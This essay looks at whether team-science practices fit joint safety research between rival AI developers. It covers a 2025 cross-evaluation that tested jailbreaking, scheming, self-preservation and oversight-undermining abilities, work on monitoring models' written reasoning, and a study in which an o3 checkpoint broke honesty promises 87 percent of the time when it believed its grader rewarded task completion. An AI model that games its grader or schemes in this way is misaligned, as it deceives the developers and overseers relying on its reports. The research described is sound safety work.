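# Team science and joint AI safety research: which ways of coordinating and sharing credit work between rival developers

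## What is team science, and what does it assume about the people who collaborate?

Team science is collaborative, interdependent research by more than one person. The name also covers the study of such research, including why some joint projects succeed while others stall, though specialists often call this field "the science of team science." Most research now fits the definition. By 2013, 90 percent of papers had two or more authors, according to the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015). Most teams are still small, and about 95 percent of that year's papers had ten authors or fewer.

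The field's findings bear on a newer kind of collaboration, in which AI developers (companies that train and sell advanced AI models) have begun to do some safety research with each other and with academic groups. Safety research aims to find and prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. These companies also compete for the same customers and staff, so it is unclear which of the scientists' ways of coordinating work and sharing credit would work between them. A safety consortium is a lasting arrangement in which several organisations do or fund safety research together under agreed rules. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of one whose members are rival AI developers, so any answer has to rely on analogy and a few cases.

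### How far a team mixes its disciplines

In unidisciplinary research, everyone uses the methods and concepts of one field. Multidisciplinary research adds together separate contributions from specialists in different fields, who may work in parallel, meet occasionally to exchange results, and keep their own ways of thinking. Interdisciplinary research combines data, methods and concepts from several fields into one analysis. Transdisciplinary research creates new concepts or methods that go beyond the fields it started from, often with help from people outside science.

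The National Research Council uses archaeology to show the difference between multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary research. Work at the Maya site of Seibal in Guatemala was multidisciplinary because specialists studied plaster, animal bone, ceramics and stone tools separately, and such studies often ended up in an appendix. The project at Copan in Honduras was interdisciplinary because researchers combined inscriptions, skeletons, bone chemistry and ceramics into a single account of how a ruling dynasty rose. Lewis Binford's research among the Nunamiut people of Alaska was transdisciplinary because he and his colleagues drew on ethnography, ecology, statistics and other fields to develop a new approach to studying how hunter-gatherers settle and move.

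### Where the field came from and what it recommends

Hall, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *The Science of Team Science*, trace the field to a 2006 conference at the US National Institutes of Health. Stokols, Hall and colleagues (2008), in an overview with the same main title, attribute the field's rapid emergence largely to concern over whether public and private spending on team research was cost-effective. Researchers in older fields had studied the history of science or counted papers and citations, but they rarely studied teamwork itself.

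Much of the advice on team science is in two reports from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The committee behind the 2015 report, which the National Science Foundation requested, concluded that decades of psychological research had shown how a team's internal processes affect its results. It saw the most promise in choosing members carefully, training them to work together and training their leaders. It also found that universities mostly lack clear criteria for judging one person's contribution to a team's work, which can discourage young academics from joining. One of its nine recommendations was that funders require each team proposal to include a collaboration plan describing how the participants would work together, because reviewers were looking almost entirely at scientific merit.

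A second committee wrote the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), which identifies coordination, information-sharing and conflict management as the most important processes, along with a shared understanding of the work and of who knows what. Its practical advice includes writing a team charter, developing a shared language, managing the project systematically and holding regular debriefs on what went well and badly. The report is roughly as pessimistic about incentives as its predecessor, finding that many rules on promotion, authorship and resource-sharing still appear to discourage people from joining science teams.

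### Seven features that make team research hard

The National Research Council's 2015 committee named seven features that make team science difficult. Projects often need these features to reach their goals, so the committee advised managing them and leaving out any that the scientific problem does not require.

- High diversity of membership. A breast cancer project on Chicago's South Side brought natural and social scientists together with local residents. The residents helped to rank wellness messages for 12- to 16-year-olds as the most important action, which the investigators would not have thought of by themselves.
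- Deep knowledge integration. Research centres on obesity, nutrition, exercise and cancer had to join social, behavioural and biological research, whose practitioners differ in terminology, methods and values.
- Large size. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, ultimately employed 130,000 people at several sites.
- Goal misalignment with other teams. The James Webb Space Telescope depended on many academic and industry teams. By 2012 the expected cost was nine times the original figure and the expected delay was a decade. Reviewers blamed poor alignment of the teams, but also budgets that had not allowed for the difficulty of the new technology.
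- Permeable boundaries, meaning that people join and leave as the work changes. A crop research centre in Mexico had bred new varieties in laboratories and greenhouses that farmers did not widely adopt. It then brought the farmers into the project, and had to fit their knowledge to its own scientific standards.
- Geographic dispersion. Institutions in the United States, India, China, Japan and Canada planned the Thirty Meter Telescope together, and their experts rarely met in person.
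- High task interdependence. In the search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, some physicists ran the collider and detectors while others analysed the data. Neither group could get anywhere without the other.

### How much of this rests on studies of scientists

The 2025 committee warned that the literature on science teams specifically is limited and that much of the research behind its advice comes from the general study of teams. The evidence on team processes in the 2015 report came mainly from military, business and health care teams. The National Academies describe practical reasons for the shortage: little money goes to such studies, whole teams are hard to recruit, and scientists are busy and sometimes sceptical of surveys and interviews.

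It can be reasonable to apply findings about teams in one setting to another. Airlines developed crew training to reduce cockpit errors, and hospitals later adapted it for patient care. The 2015 committee relied on this sort of record when it assumed that findings about other kinds of teams would inform advice to scientists. The 2025 committee was more cautious and thought the distinctive features of science teams might limit how far those findings apply. Using the advice for rival AI developers extends it further, from scientists in general to scientists whose employers compete in a market.

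The studies that do look at scientists are of little help with that step. Hall and colleagues screened 3,743 articles and kept 109, all on research in academic, government or publicly funded settings. They deliberately excluded industry teams. Sixty-two percent of the studies they kept used publication data, which, as the reviewers point out, mostly capture collaborations that went well enough to produce a paper. A joint project that two companies abandoned during contract negotiations would not appear in such data. The field's generally positive findings about large, complex teams therefore deserve less weight, and probably less still for companies than for universities.

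### Disciplines and organisations are different boundaries

The 2015 report uses "high diversity of membership" for teams that span different disciplines and for teams that span different institutions, but these need separating because they face different obstacles. A biologist and a sociologist at one university may misunderstand each other's terms and disagree about what counts as evidence, yet they share an employer and have little reason to keep secrets from each other. Two machine learning researchers at competing developers have probably read the same papers and would quickly understand each other if their employers let them talk.

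Hall and colleagues, who review the two boundaries separately, observe that scientists with little overlap in expertise may struggle to communicate, while those with a lot may find it hard to build trust because they compete for resources and reputation. Safety researchers at rival developers are closer to the second group. Advice aimed at the disciplinary boundary, such as using analogies to expose hidden disagreements, may therefore be sound but do little to help them trust each other. It is more useful when a developer works with, say, psychologists or lawyers at a university, because that project crosses both boundaries.

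### Three assumptions behind the advice

Much of the advice assumes that team members share a goal, can exchange information freely and can share the reward. Both committees knew of exceptions but mostly treated them as problems that good management could reduce, which is reasonable for a university research centre. The claim that rival developers violate these assumptions more seriously is an inference from how such companies make money, not a research finding.

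The shared goal is built into the definitions. The 2025 committee counts as a team member anyone in a science team ["working toward a shared goal"](#)

The National Academies define linked groups of teams by the higher goals they have in common. Suppose two developers build a test for deception in AI models. Both want the test to be good, but each also wants its own next model to pass on schedule and would rather not have a competitor see it fail. A charter can record that conflict but not remove it. The developers still share some goals, since a serious accident with one company's model could bring public distrust and new regulation on all of them. The individual researchers may also agree completely even when their employers do not.

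Many of the recommended practices depend on free exchange. Members cannot learn who knows what, or hold an honest debrief, if they have to withhold much of what they know. The 2015 committee says that individuals in large groups tend to "hoard" their unique knowledge, and treats this as a habit to overcome. But companies often require employees to withhold knowledge, and those who don't comply may lose their jobs. The details a safety researcher most wants, such as how a model was trained or what an unreleased model can do, may also be useful to a competitor.

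Academic co-authors can also share rewards more easily than rival developers can. Two co-authors can both list a paper when they apply for promotion, but a customer who picks one developer's model over another's benefits only one of them. The National Research Council noticed a version of this problem in partnerships between universities and companies, where academics are rewarded for publications and industry scientists for meeting business benchmarks. *Organizational change readiness for team science* (2026), drawing on an earlier review, lists fear of losing credit among the things that make even academic researchers less ready to collaborate.

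### Why universities manage better

Universities compete too, for grants, staff, students and credit for being first. Hall and colleagues list "collaborators who are also competitors" among the special conditions of scientific work. But this competition has not stopped universities from working together, since the growth in co-authored papers since 1960 came from groups that span more than one university.

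The most likely explanation is that academics get credit for a discovery by publishing it. A research group may keep quiet until the paper is ready, but after that it wants its competitors to read, use and cite the result, because a rival's success with the idea adds to the discoverer's reputation. A company that gives away a commercially useful method can't be as sure of getting anything back. Scientists also have more freedom than most employees to choose their partners. They often join teams voluntarily and belong to several at once, and they can leave a bad one.

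The difference is one of degree. Universities file patents, and developers publish some of their research. Governments also increasingly restrict what universities may share. The National Academies cite American security rules for institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. They also cite a 2023 Florida law that restricts partnerships between the state's public universities and institutions in seven countries, including China. Safety findings with little commercial value may pass between companies almost as easily as between universities.

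### A test for each mechanism

To judge whether a team science practice could work between rivals, we need to know which of these assumptions it depends on and whether something else could replace the ones rivals don't meet. The Manhattan Project shows that a substitute can exist. Its leaders coordinated a vast workforce while keeping the purpose of the work secret, so most of the people involved couldn't exchange information freely or know, in any meaningful sense, what goal they shared. The substitute was a single government that ran the project and paid for it. Rival developers have no common boss, so their substitute would have to come from contracts, outside referees or a careful division of the work.

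This test gives quite different results for two pieces of the committees' advice. A debrief on what went wrong requires candour, and a competitor may be able to profit from what it hears. The 2015 committee also suggested that scattered teams give some tasks to semi-independent units at each site, so that members do not need constant electronic communication. This requires much less trust, because each developer could do its share internally and hand over only the result, although somebody would still have to check that the results were comparable.

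## What joint safety research have AI developers and outside groups done so far?

Rival developers have signed the same papers, tested each other's models and founded an industry body together, but most of their closer research has been with outside groups that don't sell AI models. Signing a paper commits a company to almost nothing, while a standing body needs money, staff and rules. A body with strict rules may still involve very little shared research, so it makes sense to judge how binding an arrangement is separately from how much research it involves.

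### Position papers

In 2025 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper is about monitoring that text, which its subtitle calls a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Isaac and Larter (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, cite it in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* as an example of the company's research with the institute.

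Singapore organised something similar on a larger scale in May 2026, when it held a two-day meeting on which safety problems researchers should work on first. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote up the outcome in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. About ten of the contributors work for companies that develop AI models, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft and their Chinese competitors Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei.

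All of them took part as individuals, and their views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers. None of the 14 steering committee members listed a company that sells AI models as an affiliation, and most came from universities and research institutes. The closest the American developers had to a representative was Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the secretariat with two AI safety organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The developers probably contributed little beyond staff time.

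The main product was a four-part research agenda on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The contributors made the last part separate in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that can act by themselves), including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Developers supplied information about their own practices for this report, so they exchanged some working knowledge as well as opinions.

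Casper and Mindermann argue that companies often have a shared interest in research on managing risks, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property." That exception could be large, since it probably covers how a company trains its models. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If they are right, joint research can fix only part of the problem, however well the companies coordinate it.

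### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and published their findings separately. OpenAI (2025) described this cross-evaluation as the first of its kind. Anthropic said on its *Alignment Science Blog* that the two assessments were simultaneous.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's staff used the Claude models through a public interface, as an ordinary programmer would. Both companies' main concession was to relax some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

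OpenAI grouped its results into four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI wanted to know | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model put its standing instructions ahead of a user's conflicting request, and keep them secret? | The Claude models did best on conflicting instructions, slightly ahead of o3. They kept secrets as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models or slightly better. |
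| Jailbreaking | Can a user trick the model into ignoring its safety training? | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini, although they matched o3 in one scenario once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. |
| Hallucination | Does the model make up facts when it can't look them up? | The Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more. |
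| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or pursue hidden aims? | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. |

Anthropic's tests differed somewhat. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the companies looked for problems including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, help with human misuse, and abilities that could undermine oversight. OpenAI reported that o3 and its other reasoning models had performed well in a range of Anthropic's scenarios, but accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement, for example in how readily OpenAI's models cooperated with misuse. Summarising both sets of tests, VentureBeat reported that reasoning models from both companies resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such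 as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

Neither company's models did best in all four areas OpenAI tested. OpenAI advised against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knows its own models better than its rival's, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Some of the tests may also have favoured the Claude models. Human testers had created the conversations about conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. OpenAI noted that Claude may have other weaknesses that those conversations did not test.

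OpenAI already knew much of what the exercise showed. Its own tests had found that reasoning models did well, and it was already working on most of the areas where Anthropic found weaknesses. It learned more new things from Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including some on whistleblowing and some on what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought that more standardisation and better shared software would make future rounds easier. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic hoped the exercise would help AI alignment testing mature as a field.

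The cross-evaluation's design required little trust. The 2015 National Research Council committee had suggested giving scattered teams tasks that each site could do semi-independently, and the design was close to that. Each company chose its own tests, ran them with its own tools, wrote its own report and presumably paid its own costs. Neither had to reveal how it trained its models or show the other an unreleased one.

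The timing also helped. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and published its findings on August 27, so it could present several weaknesses in its older models as problems that GPT-5 had reduced, and it did so repeatedly. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a company will find it much easier to let a competitor criticise an older model than one it is about to sell. The companies might not have continued the arrangement after a serious finding about an unreleased product.

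### Reviews by outside groups

A reviewer that isn't a competitor can do some of the same work. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That month, METR also summarized its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and what OpenAI did in response.

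METR, a small organisation, published these reviews five days apart. It was therefore examining safety work at two rival developers at about the same time, and neither developer had to show its work to the other. METR's staff could presumably also use general lessons about good methods from one company at the next, even if they had to keep the details confidential.

However, the developer still decides whether to ask for a review and what the reviewer can see. A reviewer of a company's own report starts from the questions the company chose to address, whereas in the cross-evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's public models on any question they liked.

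### Co-authored research

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has eight authors from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and lists a contact address at each. As co-authors, they had to agree on one method and one set of conclusions, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not need to do in 2025.

They studied whether training can teach a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of doing what its developers intended. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved partway through a training run that included no safety training, rather than the versions it sold to customers. An outside group could hardly have done the experiment alone, and Anthropic had no comparable access in the cross-evaluation.

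The results were unfavorable to OpenAI. A late version of o3 broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 percent of the time when the researchers led it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9 percent when they led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI's researchers endorsed the conclusion that this sort of training may produce models that act against their developers' intentions. As in the cross-evaluation, the commercial risk was probably modest, because o3 already powered ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 and was an old model by July 2026.

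Apollo is an easier partner than a rival would be because it does not sell a competing model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both named it as a partner in testing their models. At least two of the co-authors, Bronson Schoen and Evgenia Nitishinskaya, had already written a paper together in 2026, so the project built on an existing working relationship.

The paper also covers Anthropic's Claude models, but only through published evidence. Højmark and colleagues used Anthropic's own documents to argue that other developers' systems show similar behaviour. So OpenAI and Apollo learned something useful from a competitor without working with it. Some of the benefits that people hope to get from joint research may be easier to get if developers publish more.

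Researchers at rival developers also co-wrote the 2025 position paper about monitoring models' reasoning. A position paper probably needs less confidential material than an experiment on unreleased models, which could help explain why their employers were willing to cooperate on it.

### Partnerships with governments

Google DeepMind has worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test its most capable models since the institute began in November 2023. In December 2025 the two extended this work to research through a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that usually isn't legally binding. According to Isaac and Larter, the company will share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports.

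They chose three subjects. The first continues the work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The second is how a model might harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly. For the third, researchers will simulate real work tasks, ask experts to score them and use the results to help predict effects on the labour market.

As announced, this exchange is more open than any of those between rivals, probably because a government institute doesn't compete for customers. But a company may worry that officials will later use what they learn to regulate it. Isaac and Larter gave no figures for money or staff and did not explain who would settle disagreements. Their post is also an announcement by one of the partners, so it is better evidence of what Google DeepMind intended than of what it later shared.

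### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. The Forum is a permanent organisation, so its members can keep working together after any one project ends. Competition law limits what they can discuss there.

The AI Safety Fund is the part of the Forum that most resembles a research consortium. The four companies and a group of philanthropic donors announced it in October 2023, with more than $10 million to pay for safety research by independent researchers. The companies pool some of their money but don't do the research together, which avoids many of the problems of working with a competitor. OpenAI, for example, can support a university project without revealing anything to Google.

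It also limits what the research can cover. A researcher with a grant but no special access can study public models, open models and theory, but cannot repeat Højmark and colleagues' work with unreleased versions of o3 unless a developer provides them. And $10 million is a small sum for companies of this size, so the fund is weak evidence of how much they would cooperate if it became expensive.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

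In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He thought most of the money would have to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs excellent staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On September 15 OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

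The three companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that this plan stalled because a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cited reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against it. Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There seems to have been no public report of a launch by early December.

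Li Jia, a journalist at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the plan in more detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to Li, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all the testing that advanced models need.

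Membership was just as unsettled. Li reported that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This worries some competitors, including Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about risks by creating a new organisation, without necessarily solving the problem.

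Developers have also made joint promises with governments and nonprofits. On September 29 six companies agreed to a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In early December several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, had drafted. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

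None of these pledges is a research project, and the planned authority would be a standards body rather than a research consortium. A standards body decides what its members must do, such as which tests a model should undergo and who is qualified to audit the results. Developers could follow those rules without learning anything from each other, whereas the purpose of a consortium is to find out something its members don't yet know. Commercial rivalry means that consortium members have to be careful about what they reveal to each other, while in a standards body the risk is that the biggest companies will write rules that suit themselves.

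The line would be less clear if the authority did its own testing. It would then need researchers to design the tests, and it would see several rivals' models before release. Under the current plan, it would also have to develop the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. Such a standards body might end up doing more shared safety research than the Forum's grants support, even if its founders didn't intend it to.

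### How much of the work is integrated?

The cross-evaluation looks more like the archaeology at Seibal, where specialists worked separately, than the work at Copan, which produced a combined account. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to evaluate each other's models at the same time, but they did not pool their data or write a joint analysis. The Forum's fund involves even less shared work, because the companies combine their money and leave the research to others.

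The work of Højmark and colleagues is much closer to Copan. Researchers from two organisations used one method, studied confidential versions of a model and reached a common conclusion, but only one of the organisations was a developer. Google DeepMind's partnership with the British institute could become similarly close, but it also involves only one developer. The position papers are integrated in that everyone contributed to a single text, but they mainly record agreement on what others should study.

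None of these arrangements gave one developer access to another's unreleased models. Closer collaborations also tend to involve fewer competing developers. About ten developers contributed people to the Singapore Consensus, two took part in the cross-evaluation, and one worked with Apollo on o3.

Commercial rivalry is an obvious explanation for this pattern, but the companies may also not have had time to build closer projects, since OpenAI and Anthropic only ran their cross-evaluation in 2025. Some companies may also be cooperating, or have tried to and failed, without announcing it. Nearly all the evidence comes from the participants, who have little reason to describe a collaboration that went badly.

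## When does it pay competing firms to do research together?

Economists have studied this question since the 1980s. In their models, the answer depends mostly on spillover, the share of one firm's research benefit that other firms get without paying. If a competitor gets most of the benefit anyway, neither firm has much reason to do the research alone, and both can gain by agreeing to do more. If spillover is low, research mainly helps a firm take customers from the other, so two firms that coordinate would rather both do less.

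### A model of two rivals

The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, imagined two firms that sell the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. They sell everything at the price

P = a − bQ

where Q is their total output, a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether, and b measures how fast the price falls as output grows. Firm 1's cost of making one unit is

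A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the cost without any research, x₁ is firm 1's own research and x₂ is its rival's. The spillover β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.2, research that cuts a firm's own cost by a dollar also cuts its rival's cost by 20 cents. Research costs firm 1 γx₁²/2, so doubling its research quadruples what it spends.

It is easiest to start from the second decision. Once both firms have done their research, each picks the output that earns it the most, taking the other's output as fixed. Firm 1 then produces

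q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term shows how firm 2's research affects firm 1. Some of the benefit spills over to firm 1, which lowers its costs and lets it produce more. But the research also lowers firm 2's own costs, so firm 2 expands and takes part of the market. These effects cancel out when β is one half. Firm 2's research hurts firm 1 when β is lower than that and helps it when β is higher.

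Firm 1's profit works out at bq₁² − γx₁²/2. A firm acting alone keeps adding research until the next bit would cost more than it brings in. Setting the derivative of profit to zero, and using the fact that identical firms choose the same amount x, gives

(2/9b)(2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] = γx

and so each firm does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Now suppose that the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output. Each has to count the effect on its partner, 2β − 1, as well as the effect on itself, 2 − β. These add up to 1 + β, which replaces 2 − β in the condition above. Each firm then does

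x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Nothing else has changed, so cooperation raises research only if 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, which means the spillover β must be more than one half.

The calculations use a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4. With a spillover of 0.2, a firm acting alone does 10 × 1.8 / (18 − 1.8 × 1.2), or 1.14 units of research. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Spillover | Arrangement | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
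|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Alone | 1.14 | 7.58 | 11.77 |
| 0.2 | Together | 0.72 | 7.25 | 12.08 |
| 0.8 | Alone | 0.76 | 7.58 | 13.20 |
| 0.8 | Together | 1.22 | 8.13 | 13.55 |

Cooperation raises the firms' profits by a little under 3 percent in both cases. With the high spillover, the firms do 61 percent more research, and customers get more of the product at a lower price. The firms profit in the low-spillover case by agreeing to do about a third less research, and customers are worse off. So rivals may want a joint research programme even when it would lead to less research.

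D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also looked at firms that cooperate on both research and output, as a monopoly would. With a spillover of 0.8, these firms would do even more research, 1.41 units each, but would sell only 6.27 units between them. Firms and customers combined would be best off with 3.78 units of research per firm, far more than any of these arrangements produces.

The economists conceded that their model ignored many important aspects of research, and it treats the spillover, β, as a given number. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 erratum, which mainly corrected a reversed inequality, also listed some factors that would determine β in practice. General research leaks more than work on a specific product because it is harder for one company to keep the benefit to itself. Results also spread more easily between standardised products. Finally, β depends on the contract between the partners,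 and would be 1 if they set up an integrated laboratory and communicated perfectly.

Pre-competitive research is research whose results rivals agree to share because none expects a market lead from it. In the model's terms, it has a high β, and companies can share it while still competing for customers.

### What the model leaves out for safety

The firms in the model affect each other only through costs and sales. If a serious accident with one developer's AI system led to new rules for all of them, each developer's safety research would protect the others even if they never learned its findings. Partners would take that protection into account, whereas companies acting alone would ignore it. This strengthens the case for cooperation and could make joint research worthwhile even where β is below one half.

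However, many safety methods also improve the product. OpenAI and Anthropic treated hallucination as a safety problem when they tested each other's models, but customers also prefer models that make fewer things up, so a developer that finds a good fix has a reason to keep it to itself. For work like this, the low-spillover half of the table may be the better guide, and rivals who set a joint budget might do less research than they would have done separately.

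The model also assumes that firms keep their promises. Suppose the spillover is 0.8 and both firms have agreed to do 1.22 units of research. If firm 1 does only 0.78 while firm 2 keeps its word, firm 1's profit rises from 13.55 to 13.91, because it free-rides on research that firm 2 pays for. Firm 2's profit drops to 12.84, which is less than the 13.20 it would have earned with no agreement. Each firm would be tempted to do this and would worry about the other doing it.

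Sharing all results can make joint research less productive if no firm has to contribute. *SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, summarises economic theory comparing several ways of organising such research. Firms get the most useful knowledge from a joint venture in which they share all results and commit to a funding level together. They get the least when they share all results but each decides for itself how much to pay.

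### SEMATECH and the chipmakers

In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices, founded SEMATECH to improve their chip manufacturing. They were losing ground to Japanese producers. The consortium spent roughly $200 million a year, of which the US Department of Defense paid just under half. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) describe the consortium's rules and try to measure its effect on members' research spending.

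Each SEMATECH member had to contribute 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow point out that without a minimum contribution, members would have paid next to nothing and relied on the others. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies and worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. Several executives said that the technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

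SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment that all its members needed, experimented with it and told them what it had learned. It did not design or sell chips, and members continued to compete through their own internal research, which they tried to keep from each other.

SEMATECH's rules for non-members caused more trouble. At first, equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. This gave companies a reason to join and pay, but non-members and the equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept a right to buy new equipment six to nine months before non-members.

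The members also disagreed about how the consortium should spend its money. Spending on projects with equipment makers grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. LSI Logic and Micron Technology left in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, all complaining that the consortium had strayed from its original aim of developing better manufacturing processes. Some smaller companies never joined because they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

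Irwin and Klenow estimated the effect on research by comparing members with other American companies in the industry from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes from year to year. Their sample had 71 companies, including six of the fourteen founders. Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. They estimated the total reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending, and thought the most likely explanation was that members had stopped paying separately for the same work. If so, the companies were getting the same knowledge for less money.

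Flamm and Wang found serious problems with this study. They could not reproduce many of the published results using data from the original authors. Two sets of figures had been swapped, and one estimate, published as a fall of about one percentage point, should have been close to zero. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, the estimates still changed a good deal depending on which companies and years they included. On the whole, the results suggested that members had cut spending somewhat, but Flamm and Wang had little confidence in the model.

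They also argued that lower spending would not prove that SEMATECH removed duplication, because rivals who coordinate their research when spillovers are low will spend less on it, as in the upper half of the table. Shared research can even raise spending. Two companies may each have a promising project that is profitable only if they split the cost of the preliminary work.

The most convincing evidence for SEMATECH is probably that its members kept it going after the government stopped funding it in 1996, and spent more of their own money on it than before. They would have had little reason to do that if they thought they were getting nothing in return, although it doesn't tell us whether anyone outside the consortium benefited.

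### Japan's consortia

Japan had so many research consortia that researchers could compare them with each other. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to find every joint research project between companies that the Japanese government had helped to organise from 1980 to 1992, and had usable data on about 145. They counted the patents members took out in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the project. For many projects, they could also compare members with similar companies that had not joined.

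They assumed that companies learn most from others working on the same technologies, so they measured potential spillover by how similar members' patents were. They measured rivalry by how often members sold products in the same markets. Consortia whose members did similar research got clearly better results, even in the strictest test. Rivalry seemed to do some harm, but this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Basic research also went better than applied research, according to ratings by the companies' research managers, which were available for only some of the consortia.

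The size of a consortium's budget made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that its design matters more, although they acknowledge that errors in the spending data could produce the same result. The average benefit of joining was also modest. Members took out about 5 percent more American patents in the comparison that best separated the effect of joining from other differences between companies.

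Members may have held back some of their work. Before 1990 the government usually gave the patents from joint work to the consortium, so a company with a useful discovery had a reason to wait until the project ended to patent it. Members' advantage over other companies shrank between four and eight years after the start, around when most projects were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies were delaying their patents, though the companies may just have needed time to build on what they had learned. Companies also told interviewers that they often ran a parallel project of their own when a technology looked commercially promising.

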